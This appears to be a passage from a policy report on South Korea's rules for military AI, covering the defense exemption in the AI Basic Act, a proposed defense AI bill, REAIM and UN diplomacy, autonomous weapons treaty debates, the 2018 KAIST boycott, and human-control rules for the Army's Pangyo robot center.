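The European Union's AI Act also exempts military AI. A defense ministry can't easily give a civilian regulator the documents for a secret system. That is a reason to have separate rules for the military, but the Korean Act doesn't provide any.

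### Rules that could fill the gap

On 27 January 2026, five days after the AI Basic Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a separate Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence. They wanted a national strategy and a legal framework for developing defense AI (MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026)).

Support from both parties should help the bill, but it is unclear whether parliament has passed it. The National Assembly's defense committee approved 19 bills at a session that April. The Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026) highlights a law to support defense semiconductors and tougher penalties for avoiding military service, but does not mention AI among the main measures.

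South Korea's national AI ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, may influence the Army without binding it. Several ministries jointly issued them on 21 August 2026 as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI, which seems broad enough to include soldiers. But Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, as listed by the state legal translation service KLRI (2026), provides for AI ethics principles, and the Act doesn't apply to exempt defense systems.

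Military AI also needs more specific standards than a general statement of values. In a thesis that drew on a survey of 27 specialists in military AI offices and research institutes, 이상열 proposed five for the armed forces: safety, transparency, robustness, controllability and accountability. The first of the thesis's eight recommendations was to establish ethical standards, which suggests the military had no settled ones at the end of 2024, three years after the ministry published its first AI strategy.

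These standards can conflict. A robot is easier to control if it stays in constant radio contact with its operator, but it is more robust if it can continue alone when an enemy jams the signal. The Army might reasonably let a supply robot finish its delivery after losing contact, but the safer rule for an armed robot is to stop it from firing as soon as it loses contact, even if the Army then loses the robot.

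Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which South Korea joined in 1982, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require governments to publish their findings, so outsiders usually can't check how carefully a military has reviewed a weapon.

An unarmed supply robot wouldn't normally need this review. The Army should do one if it later mounts a gun on the robot, and arguably if it makes the robot part of a system that selects targets. AI complicates the timing because engineers keep retraining their models, so a review of a January version may not apply to the version in use in June.

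The Army could also write limits into its contracts. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, deals specifically with buying military AI and has a Korean edition. A contract for a Pangyo robot might require the robot to record every command and stop safely after losing contact. Such terms are easiest to add before the Army depends on one supplier.

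### South Korea's role at REAIM and the UN

South Korea's diplomats have been more active on military AI than one might expect from its domestic rules. South Korea and the Netherlands founded a series of international meetings on "responsible AI in the military domain" (REAIM), the first of which took place in The Hague in February 2023.

Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024. Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun told delegates that military AI was a "double-edged sword", because it improves what armed forces can do but causes harm if people abuse it. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which commits them to keep humans responsible for the use of military AI and to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

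Support had fallen by the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration. South Korea signed, but the United States and China didn't.

South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored a resolution on military AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. That month, South Korea also voted for a separate resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which called for more talks in New York. More than 160 countries, including South Korea, supported a follow-up to that second resolution in December 2025, while the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

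Those votes don't mean that South Korea supports a ban. In 2023 it joined the United States, Britain, Japan and others in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group that discusses them in Geneva. The draft would have prohibited only autonomous weapons that can't comply with the existing law of war, such as ones designed to attack civilians. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single country can block any agreement.

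South Korea supports talks, shared principles and existing law, but has not accepted a general ban that might limit its forces at the border.

### Binding limits or national discretion

In 2019 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them. In 2023 he and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to conclude a treaty on such weapons by 2026.

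The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Under this proposal, a system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal, which is important for South Korea because missiles from the North could arrive within minutes.

An exception to human control would be risky even in the Demilitarized Zone, where hardly any civilians live, because not everyone who crosses is attacking. In August 2024 a North Korean soldier walked across the border to defect. A gun programmed to shoot anyone coming south would have killed him, and a camera may not be able to tell a defector from an infiltrator.

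Military leaders who favor new technology tend to emphasize deterrence. Brigadier Tom Robinson, whose brigade tested the ARX robots, told West that equipment proven in Ukraine would help his soldiers "increase our lethality and deter our adversaries". The US government has also argued that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people and so reduce civilian deaths.

Both arguments have some merit, but neither requires removing people from the decision. Robinson's soldiers wanted robots that could find targets farther away, and an officer can still approve an attack on a target that a robot found. Greater accuracy would also improve a weapon that waits for permission. The case for full autonomy is strongest when waiting would defeat the purpose, such as when intercepting a missile.

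Rivalry between states is a harder problem. At the Spanish summit, Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The dilemma is acute for South Korea because North Korea voted against even a resolution calling for talks on autonomous weapons.

South Korea's record on earlier weapons treaties is mixed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention although North Korea never did, but it has stayed out of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, mainly because of the threat from the North. A government that considers mines essential to the border could easily make the same argument for autonomous guns, especially as it runs short of soldiers.

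Enforcement would be difficult too. Inspectors can count missiles, but they might need to examine software to learn whether a gun can fire by itself, and an engineer could change that software after they leave. A treaty could still require armies to keep records of who approved each attack. Those records wouldn't prevent cheating, but they would make unlawful killings easier to investigate.

A country can restrict its own forces without a treaty. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved rules for military AI that emphasize human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). South Korea could do the same through its defense AI bill. Domestic rules are easier than a treaty to adapt to local needs, but a government can also weaken them whenever they become inconvenient.

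### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, the Army's planned research partner in Daejeon, opened an AI research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The center planned to study command decisions, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. A Korean newspaper reported that it would work on autonomous weapons.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organized a boycott of KAIST. In early April, more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed his open letter. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until its president assured them that the center wouldn't develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They warned that the development of such weapons would be hard to reverse.

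KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and would not do research that violated human dignity, including work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories ended the boycott within a week.

The researchers quickly won a public promise because a university that competes internationally needs its foreign partners. But KAIST kept its center and its arrangement with Hanwha, and the dispute didn't settle what "meaningful human control" requires. Object recognition, one of the center's original subjects, can be used in rescue robots as well as weapons. Outsiders couldn't inspect the research, so they had to rely on the president's word.

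Another boycott might be less effective now. Five hubs involve several leading universities, so foreign researchers would have to boycott a large part of Korean engineering. Much of the work also takes place in secure zones, so they couldn't learn what a model was for. University students and staff may have more influence, since the hubs depend on their labor.

A university's promise also binds only the university. Ajou could refuse to work on weapons and still give the Army a walking policy that another contractor later puts on an armed robot. To prevent that, Ajou would need a condition in its agreement with the Army, such as a new legal review before anyone reuses the model in a weapon. The Army might resist a permanent ban on reuse, but it would have a harder time objecting to a review that international law may require anyway.

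### What Pangyo has published

The Pangyo center doesn't appear to have published any rule on human control. Neither Jhoo's report on the opening nor the later accounts of Noh's plans for the center mention one. The Army may have internal rules that apply there, but companies and the public haven't seen them and so can't judge them.

Because the center's stated missions are protective, its staff may not have considered such a rule urgent. But one of those missions is bomb disposal, in which a robot may have to place a charge beside a shell and someone has to decide when to detonate it. The robot's camera might miss a soldier behind a wall or a farmer who has walked back into the area.

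A simple first rule would require a qualified technician to approve every detonation and bar the robot from setting off a charge after losing contact. This would add little delay, because the team has to clear the area beforehand anyway. The center could test the rule in its first bomb disposal trials by cutting the radio link with an inert charge in place and checking that nothing fires.
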